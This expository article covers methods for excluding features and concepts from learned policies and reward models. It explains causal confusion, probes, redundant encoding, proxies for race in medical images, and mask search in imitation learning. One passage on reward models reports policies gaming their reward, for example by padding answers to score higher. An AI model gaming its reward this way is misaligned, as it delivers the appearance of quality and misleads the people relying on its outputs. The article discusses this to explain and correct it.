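# Excluding features and concepts from learned policies and reward models

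## What does it mean to exclude a feature or a concept?

People who build machine-learning systems often want a system's behaviour not to depend on certain information. For instance, a ranking of job applicants should not depend on gender, and a grade for a chatbot's answer should not depend on its word count. An *exclusion filter* is any step meant to stop a named feature or concept from influencing a system. This definition does not specify what counts as stopping that influence, which can mean several things even for a feature as simple as a dashboard light.

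Suppose engineers train a neural network to drive by imitating people. Their recordings pair each camera image with what the human driver did with the wheel and pedals at that moment. The images include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver presses the brake. Because the light and braking nearly always occur together in the recordings, the network can match the human braking very well with the rule "brake when the light is on". That rule is useless on the road, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this case to introduce policies that treat an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

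The engineers want the network to ignore the light. This could mean that no pixel of the light reaches the network. It could also mean, much more strongly, that nothing the network receives reveals whether the light is on. Or the engineers could allow the network to receive the light, and even represent it internally, as long as switching it on or off never changes the driving.

### Policies, rewards and preferences

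A *policy*, or controller, is a learned function from what a system observes to what it does. The driving network is a policy that maps an image to a steering angle and pedal positions. A language model that writes answers is also a policy, with the user's prompt as the observation and the whole answer as the action.

In *imitation learning*, engineers fit the policy to demonstrations. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, they train a network to predict what the expert driver did at the moment each image was recorded. This training does not distinguish the expert's reasons for braking from things that merely accompany braking.

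*Reinforcement learning* replaces the expert with a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Over many trials, training strengthens the choices that led to more reward, and the policy learns to heat the room when it is cold.

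Nobody can write down a reward like that for "a good answer to this question". *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way round the difficulty: a person looks at two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Developers of language models do the same with pairs of answers, and then train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. A common choice, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to comparisons:

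$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores predict that people will choose each answer half the time, and a lead of one point predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Training picks the scores that best fit the comparisons people made. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

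In the last step the developers optimise the policy against the reward model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, developers usually subtract a penalty for the distance between the two, with a weight $\beta$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that solves this problem exactly:

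$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Raising an answer's score by $\beta$ multiplies its odds against any other answer by $e$, about 2.7, whatever the reason for the increase. If the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer longer answers, and the reward model learned to add points for length, optimisation will favour long answers just as it favours correct ones.

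### Features, concepts and directions

A *feature* is a measurable property of an input or an output that a program can compute directly, such as speed, a joint angle or the number of words in an answer. A *concept* is a property that people can name but that no single input value represents, such as gender, flattery or "this is a test". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with image classifiers. These classifiers take in pixel values, whereas people think in terms like "striped", which doesn't describe any single pixel. The paper therefore defines a concept by examples, such as photographs of striped objects compared with random photographs.

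The line between features and concepts is not sharp. Lamparth and colleagues list sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a feature of answers alongside length, although scoring sycophancy requires judgment and measuring length only requires counting. The brake light example involves both a feature and a concept. "This patch of pixels is bright" is a feature, while "the car is already braking" is a concept. The light is only one sign that the car is braking, and another is a run of frames in which the road approaches more and more slowly. A correlated signal like this, from which one can wholly or partly reconstruct the excluded one, is called a *proxy*.

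Inside a network, each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. This list is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer, and one can picture it as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space. The standard illustration, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace to early language models, uses the vectors for single words:

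$$\text{king} - \text{queen} \approx \text{man} - \text{woman}$$

If the relation holds, the same step through the space leads from each male word to its female counterpart, and that step is a direction for gender. Kim and colleagues find a direction for "striped" by recording the activations that both sets of photographs produce, fitting a flat boundary between the two groups of activations, and taking the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists concepts that some networks represent with other shapes instead of a direction, such as a circle for the days of the week.

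A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read a concept from a representation. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a guess:

$$\hat{z} = g(w^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the representation, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant, and $g$ a function that converts the total into an output such as a probability. More flexible probes put extra layers between $h$ and the guess, so they can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

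*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses "feature" to mean a structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, not a property of the input, so the term is easy to misread. The paper also allows for concepts that people have no words for. An exclusion filter cannot exclude these concepts, because it needs a target that somebody can specify.

### Where a filter can sit

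The most direct place to exclude a feature is the input. For example, engineers can paint the dashboard black in every image a driving policy receives, both during training and on the road. The masked pixels then cannot affect the driving, and no experiment is needed to show this. The method works when the feature is confined to a known part of the input. Gender in a job application is not, because the clubs, schools and phrasing can still indicate it after the title and first name are deleted.

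A filter can also act on the representation. If a probe's weights $w$ mark the direction of a concept, one can remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

With two activations and $w$ along the first axis, the point $(3, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. Later layers receive $\tilde{h}$ in place of $h$. Removing a direction suits concepts because a direction can represent something spread thinly over the whole input. However, Barez and colleagues caution that finding one direction that controls a behaviour does not rule out that the network also represents the concept elsewhere.

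Where training uses a reward, a filter can sit there as well. The designers estimate how strongly the score depends on a feature $\phi$ and subtract that contribution:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

The coefficient $g$ comes from a fixed set of example answers. If each extra hundred words adds half a point in that set, the filter subtracts a point and a half from the score of a three-hundred-word answer. The filter changes only the reward used in training, not the policy's inputs or activations, so the system that people use contains no filter. This method does not work for imitation, which has no reward to correct. A reward model is also a network with inputs and a representation, so designers can apply masking or projection to it too.

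### Absent, unrecoverable, unused

Three claims about a filter sound alike.

- The signal is *absent* if the variable that carries it is not among the numbers that pass the filter. One can check this by looking at how the system is wired.
- The signal is *unrecoverable* if no predictor of a stated kind, working from what does pass, can guess it better than a constant guess would. The claim is always relative to a kind of predictor, a place in the system and a body of data.
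- The signal is *unused* if changing it, with everything else held fixed, leaves the system's output as it was.

Absence is the easiest form of exclusion to achieve, but it guarantees the least. Covering the dashboard with a black rectangle removes the brake light from the image, but a policy can still infer braking from how the road's apparent motion slows.

Use is a causal matter, and the brake light shows why correlation cannot settle it. In the recordings, the probability of braking given a lit indicator is close to 1. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) sets against this a different quantity, the probability of braking when somebody reaches in and switches the light on, which statisticians write with a "do":

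$$P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake})$$

The equation holds for human drivers, who would not brake because a mechanic had wired the light to stay on. A policy that ignores the light should also satisfy it, but so could a policy that uses the light, because the equation concerns an average over all scenes. When the light comes on, a policy could brake more in some scenes and less in others, with the changes cancelling out. A stricter condition requires the same action with the light on and off in every scene.

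Recoverability and use can come apart in both directions, and two lines are enough to show it. Let $z$ be $+1$ when the light is on and $-1$ when it is off, let $x$ record whether a pedestrian is in the road, and let $r$ be a fair coin flip, $+1$ or $-1$:

1. The representation is $h = (x, z)$ and the output is $x$.
2. The representation is $h = (r, rz)$ and the output is $r \cdot rz = z$.

On the first line, a probe can read the light perfectly from the second number, yet the light has no effect on the output. This can also happen in real networks because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a representation can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses.

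On the second line the output *is* the light, but a linear probe can't recover the light from $h$. When the light is on, $h$ is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$; when it is off, $h$ is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. Both pairs average to $(0,0)$, so logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, ends up with zero weights and makes the same guess every time. A probe that can multiply the two numbers recovers the light. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have often taken poor probe performance to mean that the property is missing from the representation, which would be the wrong conclusion here.

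The weak probe is partly at fault. If no function can recover $z$ from $h$, and the output depends only on $h$, then the output cannot track $z$ on the same data. But in many networks, the output also depends on information that bypasses $h$. Suppose $rz$ passes through the layer that the engineers examine while $r$ takes a different path. Then $rz$ on its own is a fair coin flip whether the light is on or off, so every possible probe fails at that layer, but the network can still multiply $rz$ by $r$ later to recover $z$.

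"Unused" is harder to define for a concept than for the light bulb. The light bulb can be switched on or off without changing the rest of the scene, but it is much less clear what it means to change an applicant's gender while holding everything else fixed. Perhaps only the name and pronouns should change, or perhaps the sports team and the gap in employment should too. Two auditors who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either being mistaken.

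### Why designers want exclusions

The driving engineers want robustness. De Haan and colleagues divide a driver's surroundings into causes of the driver's actions and nuisance variables, such as the light, that only correlate with those actions. Once the network is driving, its own actions affect what it observes next, so correlations from the recordings can break, but the link between a pedestrian and the need to brake remains. Robustness therefore requires only that the policy not use the nuisance signal. Making the signal unrecoverable would be excessive and probably harmful, because a policy that could not tell from the moving scene whether the car was slowing down would drive badly.

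Fairness can require more than removing a concept's effect on the output. Kim and colleagues name gender and protected groups among the concepts an analyst may want to examine. If an employer only runs one ranking program, it may be enough that gender has no effect on the ranking. But if the employer shares the program's internal representations with others who will train their own programs on them, nobody can guarantee what those programs will use, so it is safer to make gender impossible to recover from the representations.

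With reward models, the worry is that the policy will game the reward. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what people want, and optimising it too hard produces answers that score well without being good. Padding answers to make them longer is a familiar example. A designer who subtracts the contribution of length hopes that the policy will stop padding, but the coefficient $g$ describes answers the designer already has, not those the policy will produce after training. It is also not obvious how much to subtract. Lamparth and colleagues stress that features like length are partly informative about quality, since some long answers are padded and others are long because the question needed it.

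## Can a system reconstruct an input that it is not given?

Blacking out the dashboard hides the brake light, but the slowing motion of the road still shows that the car is braking. This is *redundant encoding*, in which the remaining inputs together wholly or partly determine the withheld one. A network can learn to exploit this without being told to, because training moves it towards functions of its inputs that lower the error or raise the reward. Sometimes such a function includes an estimate of the withheld signal.

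### Many weak proxies

As an illustration, suppose designers withhold a signal $Z$ with variance 1. They leave $k$ visible inputs, each equal to $Z$ plus its own independent noise of variance 4:

$$X_i = Z + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_i) = 4$$

One input alone is a poor guide. Its variance is 5, and $Z$ contributes only 1 of that, so the input recovers 20% of the variance of $Z$. Averaging all $k$ inputs leaves $Z$ intact but shrinks the variance of the noise to $4/k$. The share that the average recovers is therefore

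$$\frac{1}{1+4/k} = \frac{k}{k+4}$$

| Visible inputs | Share of $Z$'s variance recovered | Correlation with $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.98 |

An engineer who checks the inputs one at a time, and deletes any whose correlation with $Z$ exceeds 0.5, would keep all twenty. Deleting ten of them at random would still leave enough to recover 71% of the variance in $Z$. Inspecting the trained weights wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the network's target is $Z$ plus unrelated variation, the best linear fit gives each of the twenty inputs a weight of only 1/24, about 0.04, but the weighted sum is the best linear estimate of $Z$.

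The formula assumes that the noise is independent across inputs. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between every two inputs, twenty inputs recover only 32% of the variance of $Z$, and adding more never raises this above a third. Each input still has a correlation of 0.45 with $Z$, so the individual correlations cannot be used to tell this case from the one in the table. They can also all be zero when the inputs together determine $Z$ exactly, as with the coin flip $r$ and the product $rz$ in the previous section. An engineer has to fit a predictor to all the inputs at once to find out what they reveal, and the predictor has to be flexible enough to combine them.

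### Fairness through unawareness

The simplest fairness rule for an automated decision, known as *fairness through unawareness*, is to leave the protected attribute, such as race or gender, out of the inputs. The standard argument against it is redundant encoding, which means that other inputs carry the same information. If past managers favoured men, a program trained to reproduce their decisions will be more accurate if it estimates gender, and an application form contains plenty of information it can use to do so.

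Withholding can also prevent a correction. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a program predicts applicants' ability $U$, with variance 1, from an exam score. Half the applicants had coaching, which has nothing to do with ability. Coaching adds a point to the score, and its absence costs a point:

$$X = U + G, \qquad G = \pm 1$$

Without $G$, the best linear prediction of ability is $X/2$, which is on average one point higher for coached applicants than for equally able applicants who had no coaching. With $G$, the program can compute $X - G$, which equals $U$, and the gap disappears. The program without $G$ never reconstructs it. Its predictions depend on coaching because it cannot separate the effect of coaching from ability in $X$.

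The title of *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) directly answers the unawareness rule. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) likewise argues that algorithms should account for the social biases behind the data and compensate for them, rather than simply ignore protected attributes.

Withholding $Z$ does work under some conditions. If the visible inputs, including everything the system can accumulate over time, are jointly independent of $Z$, no function of them can track $Z$, however large the network. If proxies exist but an estimate of $Z$ would not improve performance, training does not push the system to form one. The second condition is easy to misjudge. For instance, coaching has no bearing on ability, yet knowing about it improves the prediction because it helps the program interpret the score.

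### Navigation without sight

A system with memory can combine inputs across time as well as across sensors. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested how far this goes with simulated robots that had no camera, touch sensor or map. It used reinforcement learning to train them to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, the policy received only the goal's coordinates and the robot's own position and heading. The policy was a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next.

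In houses that were new to them, the blind robots reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts. A policy with a depth camera, which other researchers had trained on a larger set of houses, reached it in 94.0%. The blind robots took longer routes, scoring 62.9% for path efficiency compared with the sighted policy's 83.0%. Without memory they almost never reached the goal, and their success rate rose with the length of the memory, up to about a thousand steps.

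The remaining inputs still contained information about the walls. When a robot tries to move forward and its position does not change in the usual way, it has probably hit something. A linear probe could detect collisions from the robot's memory with 98% accuracy, even though the robot had no collision sensor. A long record of positions and collisions outlines the rooms of a house, although a single collision reveals little.

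To see how much of the layout the memory held, the researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from it. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network moved along the same route. The reconstruction was rough, and some of it came from regularities in how people build houses. For example, when a robot had followed one wall, the drawing network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

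The robots' memory was also useful for navigation. Wijmans and colleagues trained a second blind policy to use the memory that a robot had at the end of a trip. Given a copy of that memory, the second robot made the same trip with a path efficiency of 85.0%, and it took shortcuts where the first robot had followed walls. Memory from an untrained network helped no more than an empty memory, which shows that the useful spatial information came from training and not from the network's architecture alone.

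The researchers found no convincing evidence of such maps in the memory of robots with a depth camera. They conjecture that training produces easier solutions when the inputs allow them. If so, withholding an input can lead a system to reconstruct it. This kind of inference doesn't always require memory, since an imitation policy that receives a few successive observations can infer its past actions from them.

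### Word order without position inputs

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, combines information from different words through *attention*. Attention updates each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the words it can attend to. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so designers usually add a signal for each word's position.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) left out the position signal. They compared models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 13.10 without position inputs and 13.05 with learned ones. The best position method they tried reached 12.51. Leaving out position made the models slightly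 worse in every comparison.

The likely proxy is the *causal mask*, which restricts each word to itself and the words before it so that the model cannot use the next word when predicting it. Suppose the first word carries a distinctive mark, and the model takes an even average at each later word over all the words the mask allows. The mark then makes up half of the average at the second word and a hundredth at the hundredth word, so its share gives the position. This is a simplified picture, but Haviv and colleagues similarly conjecture that their models estimate how many words come before each one.

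A test of this idea used masked language models, which fill in blanks and can attend to words on both sides. Every word then attends to the same number of words, so the model cannot infer position from that number. Perplexity was 147.18 without position inputs, against 4.06 with learned ones. With no proxy available, withholding the position inputs did remove the information, and the model became nearly useless because it needed word order.

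Haviv and colleagues also trained probes to predict each word's position from the causal model's representations. The probes did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle layers they did about as well as on a model with learned position inputs. To check whether the model used word order, the researchers shuffled the words before the one it had to predict. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, whereas shuffling would not have affected a model that ignored order.

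*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment on an untrained causal transformer with random weights and random input vectors. Probes could recover position from it, and did so better as the number of layers grew. The variance of the attention output carries information about position because it shrinks along the text, as later outputs average over more vectors. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a different carrier, the similarity of nearby embeddings, which are the vectors that represent words. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, so a designer who blocked one might leave the other in place.

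### Race in medical images

There is at least a plausible explanation for how the withheld information gets through in the examples so far, but medical images are harder to explain. Radiologists generally assumed that X-rays do not show a patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On chest X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals whose images they had not trained on.

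The team then looked for the proxy. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 on one set of X-rays. Networks also performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, divided each image into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC at about 0.91, and one square alone gave between 0.60 and 0.88. Many parts of the image therefore carried overlapping information, as in the worked example, and there was no obvious part to delete.

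Gichoya and colleagues concluded that proxies such as body build and disease did not explain the result. That conclusion may be too strong, because they tested only a handful of recorded variables and an image can show many more. The AUC also fell to 0.75 after they trained on data with equal disease distributions across groups, which suggests that disease may explain part of the result. But balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for some of the fall.

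*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) found much weaker results with ultrasound videos of the heart. On patients from a second hospital, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers then linked race to age or sex in the training data. In the most extreme version for sex, all White patients were male and all other patients were female. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the strength of the link. At the top of that range, a network that appeared to recognise race was using age or sex to predict it.

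Later work has found demographic information in more kinds of data, and some of it suggests where the information comes from. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks could still predict race from heart MRI scans after the researchers removed the heart from the images. Much of the signal lay in fat under the skin and in image artefacts. *RadDiff* (2026) cites work by Lotter on another source, differences in how hospitals take X-rays of different groups. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

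All these networks were trained to predict race, so they show that the information is available, but not whether a diagnostic system will reconstruct race when its designer withholds it. *Reading Race* describes a more relevant test, which the published article leaves out of its tables. The researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to predict race from its representation. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the group. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that features from frozen disease models revealed demographic attributes for eye and skin images as well.

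The fact that race can be recovered from the disease detector does not show that race helped it to diagnose. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Two tasks can rely on the same features but combine them differently. Suppose disease depends on $x_1 + x_2$ and race on $x_1 - x_2$, and the sum and the difference are unrelated. A disease detector has to keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so a new final layer can compute race from them even though race plays no part in the diagnosis.

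In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined six frozen networks, four of which had been trained only on ordinary images such as photographs. Linear probes could distinguish Black from White patients in all six, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90. Learning to diagnose cannot explain this result in the four networks that had never been trained on X-rays. General-purpose processing can preserve information that no training objective rewarded, as with position in the random transformer.

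The researchers also subtracted the part of each representation that varied linearly with race and refitted the disease classifiers. Average AUC fell by only 0.0015. Doing the same for heart failure, which the probes predicted less accurately than race, lowered it by 0.018. This suggests that the classifiers made little linear use of race. It does not rule out nonlinear use, because a more flexible probe could still predict race from the altered representation with an AUC of 0.91.

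### Reconstruction or legitimate use

Even when a system's output follows a proxy, the system may not be using the proxy as a substitute for the withheld signal. Suppose a company withholds applicants' ages from a program that rates drivers, but provides their scores on a reaction-time test, where older applicants tend to be slower. The program learns from past ratings and takes marks off for slow reactions. It might be penalising age indirectly, or it might be penalising slow reactions themselves, which are a fair concern in a driver.

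The numbers from the worked example show why the training data may not settle the matter. Let $Z$ be age and $X = Z + \varepsilon$ be slowness on the test, with the same variances as before and all quantities normally distributed. The past ratings, expressed as marks deducted $Y$, could have arisen in two ways:

- Supervisors penalised age itself, so $Y = Z$.
- Supervisors penalised slowness, so $Y = X/5 + \eta$, where $\eta$ is unrelated variation with variance 0.8.

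In both cases $X$ has variance 5, $Y$ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The program therefore receives statistically identical data and learns the same rule, which is to deduct $X/5$. No one can tell from its weights or behaviour which history produced the ratings. The rule reconstructs age if age penalties were the cause, but if the supervisors cared about reactions, it measures something they had reason to consider.

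An auditor who has the applicants' ages can tell these two histories apart, because age has a correlation of 1 with the deductions under the age penalty but only 0.2 under the penalty for slowness. The audit therefore requires the variable that the company withheld from the program. Similarly, Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections include patients' self-reported race where possible, so that auditors can check how systems perform for different groups.

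Having the withheld variable does not always resolve the question. If age and slowness were almost perfectly correlated, there would be too few young, slow applicants and old, quick ones to compare. Other causes may also be missing from the data. Kim, Kim and colleagues note that when subtracting a patient attribute hurts a diagnosis, the classifier may have relied on image features correlated with the attribute instead of the attribute itself. *Counterfactual Fairness* argues more broadly that criteria based only on statistical independence cannot show *how* unfairness arises, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) therefore asks researchers to state their causal assumptions. For the drivers, these would include whether slow reactions on the test lead to accidents on the road or the test mainly rewards people who are used to playing video games, which cannot be determined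 from the table of ages, test results and past ratings.

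## When does withholding an input change what a controller does?

Engineers can test a controller by letting it act and seeing whether it succeeds, which a table of past ratings does not allow. In such tests, withholding an input has sometimes made a failing controller work well and sometimes made a controller much worse. Most of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in simulators and on real robots.

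### Why more information made imitation worse

De Haan and colleagues compare two imagined driving policies. One receives an image that includes the dashboard and its brake light, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings closely, but only the policy with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The comparison is an illustration and is not based on measurements.

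Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver switches between the pedals at 10 of them. The light shows what the driver was doing a moment earlier, so a policy that uses it to repeat the last action is wrong on 10 frames. A policy that looks for pedestrians and misjudges 3% of the scenes is wrong on 30, so training favours the policy that uses the light. The mistake would show up only when the policy drives, because the light and the braking also go together in new recordings of the same driver.

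The paper calls this failure *causal misidentification*, but it is now usually called *causal confusion*, from the paper's title. To measure it, de Haan and colleagues included the previous action in the input to imitation policies in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, a small number on the screen showed the previous action. The comparison policies had the same network and demonstrations, but received random noise in place of the action or, in the games, a screen without the number.

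Policies without the extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy with the printed number predicted held-out expert actions better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played.

The same pattern had already appeared in a less artificial setting, when Wang and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path. In their figures, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, the policy with the record scored better on held-out recordings (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

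### Searching for the right mask

Masking the dashboard by hand requires somebody who already knows that the dashboard is the problem. De Haan and colleagues wanted a method that would find the mask itself. With $n$ inputs, each either kept or dropped, there are $2^n$ possible masks, which is over a billion for thirty inputs. Instead of training a policy for each, they trained one network that takes the mask as an extra input:

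$$a = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs, $G$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Training repeatedly draws a new random mask, so the network learns to act as well as it can on the inputs that the mask keeps. Because the network also receives $G$, it can distinguish an input that is zero from one that the mask has removed.

The demonstrations alone could not show which mask was right. On MountainCar, the two inputs that caused the expert's actions shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with those actions, and the nuisance input shared 0.654. A standard causal discovery test measures whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. By that measure, all three inputs carried less than 0.03 bits. The previous state and action almost completely determine the car's position and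 speed, so the test would have wrongly indicated that none of the inputs caused the expert's actions.

The researchers therefore chose the mask by experiment. In the version that uses rewards, the search repeats four steps:

1. Draw a mask.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression of reward on the mask's entries, which gives each input a weight.
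4. Make masks that keep highly weighted inputs more likely in the next draw.

The search ends by keeping the most probable mask. The regression needs only about $n$ weights, while a full table would need $2^n$ values, but it assumes that the inputs contribute separately. The other version uses an expert instead of rewards. It finds the situations where different masks lead to the most different actions, queries the expert on what to do there, and looks for the mask whose policy best matches the answers.

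On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward-based search found the correct mask, and within tens of episodes its reward was close to that of a policy that never received the previous action. GAIL, another method, trains a policy to produce behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. It needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image to 30 or 50 numbers. The search then matched a policy trained on compressed clean images in Pong and UpNDown, and helped in Enduro. In Pong, varying the numbers that the mask had dropped changed the printed digit but left the ball and paddles in place. Querying the expert also worked on MountainCar and Hopper, but not on the Atari games.

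The search also relies on each input representing a single variable, because a mask can only keep or drop an input whole. When the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each mixed the real state with the previous action, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after the reward-based search and from −140 to −165 after expert queries.

### Masks without rewards, and masks on mixed features

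These tests date from 2019 and used simple tasks. Later researchers tried to remove the method's more demanding requirements. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) dropped both the reward and the expert queries. They rely on controlling how each demonstration starts, which engineers can often do.

Suppose engineers start every drive at a random speed and a random distance from a pedestrian. In the first frame, the pedestrian's apparent size depends on the starting distance, and so does how hard the driver brakes a moment later. The brake light in that frame doesn't depend on the starting speed or distance, because the driver hasn't acted yet. In later frames, both the pedestrian's apparent size and the brake light depend on the starting conditions and on what the driver has done since.

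The masking rule turns this into a statistical test. Let $S_i$ be the variables that describe the starting state, $O_j$ a feature of the first observation, and $A_t$ the expert's action at step $t$. The rule masks $O_j$ in every frame if, for every $S_i$, every component of the action and every $t$ up to a reaction time $H$,

$$S_i \perp O_j \quad \text{or} \quad S_i \perp A_t$$

where $\perp$ means statistical independence. The rule keeps the feature if even one starting variable is related both to the feature and to an action.

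Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, this rule almost surely never masks a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert reacts within $H$ steps, that the causal relations stay the same over time, and that the expert uses only features derived from the underlying state, along with some technical conditions. They also prove that any correct mask the rule finds without randomising the starting state is still found with randomisation. In some cases, randomisation lets the rule find a correct mask it would otherwise miss, as when a hidden factor sets both the starting state and the nuisance feature.

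The rule does not mask every nuisance feature. For example, a cart balancing a pole might cast a shadow that the expert ignores. The rule keeps the shadow because both the shadow and the expert's push depend on the cart's starting position. Keeping it may do little harm here, since the shadow still tracks the cart after deployment.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a cart, and a coloured square in the corner of the image shows the expert's last push. In Reacher, the policy steers a two-jointed arm towards a target, and the position of a red dot shows the last two torques. Over five runs on each task, the masked policies did much better than ordinary behavioural cloning. On CartPole, the rule dropped exactly the feature that represented the square, and the policy performed almost as well as one for which the square had been painted over by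 hand. On Reacher, the masked policy did worse than one for which the dot had been painted over, probably because the learned features did not separate the dot cleanly from the arm.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, still searched for a mask but did not require separate features. They applied random masks to the image features of ACT, a transformer that outputs robot actions in chunks. A simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table in the same places throughout training. Ordinary ACT succeeded in 89% of attempts with these cubes present and 23% when the researchers removed them. The masked version succeeded in 96% of attempts with the cubes and, according to the paper's tables, 82% without them (the paper's text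 gives 88%).

Only part of that gain came from choosing the right mask, since a random mask reached 48%. Training ACT on demonstrations with varying numbers and positions of extra cubes did even better, at 91%, but required new demonstrations. The paper also offers a proof that dependence among the inputs does not prevent a learner from identifying how the relevant ones determine the action. The proof does not remove the difficulty de Haan and colleagues met on the rotated MountainCar, where a single input mixed a cause with a nuisance variable.

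### The copycat problem

Masking an input does little when no single input carries the unwanted signal. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame. A policy that repeats its previous action matches the expert in every frame except the one when the light changes, but on the road it would wait at the light forever.

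This can happen even when the previous action isn't an input, because two successive frames show how the car moved and therefore what the driver did. Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem* and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and recent observations make past actions easy to infer. Engineers can prevent the inference by supplying only the current frame, but a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

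To test for copying, the researchers removed velocities and forces from the inputs of six simulated robots, leaving only joint positions. They trained policies to imitate an expert from pairs of successive frames, then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six robots. On Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the imitators as for the expert. One two-legged walker fell because it kept a knee extended when it should have bent it, and some imitators controlling HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

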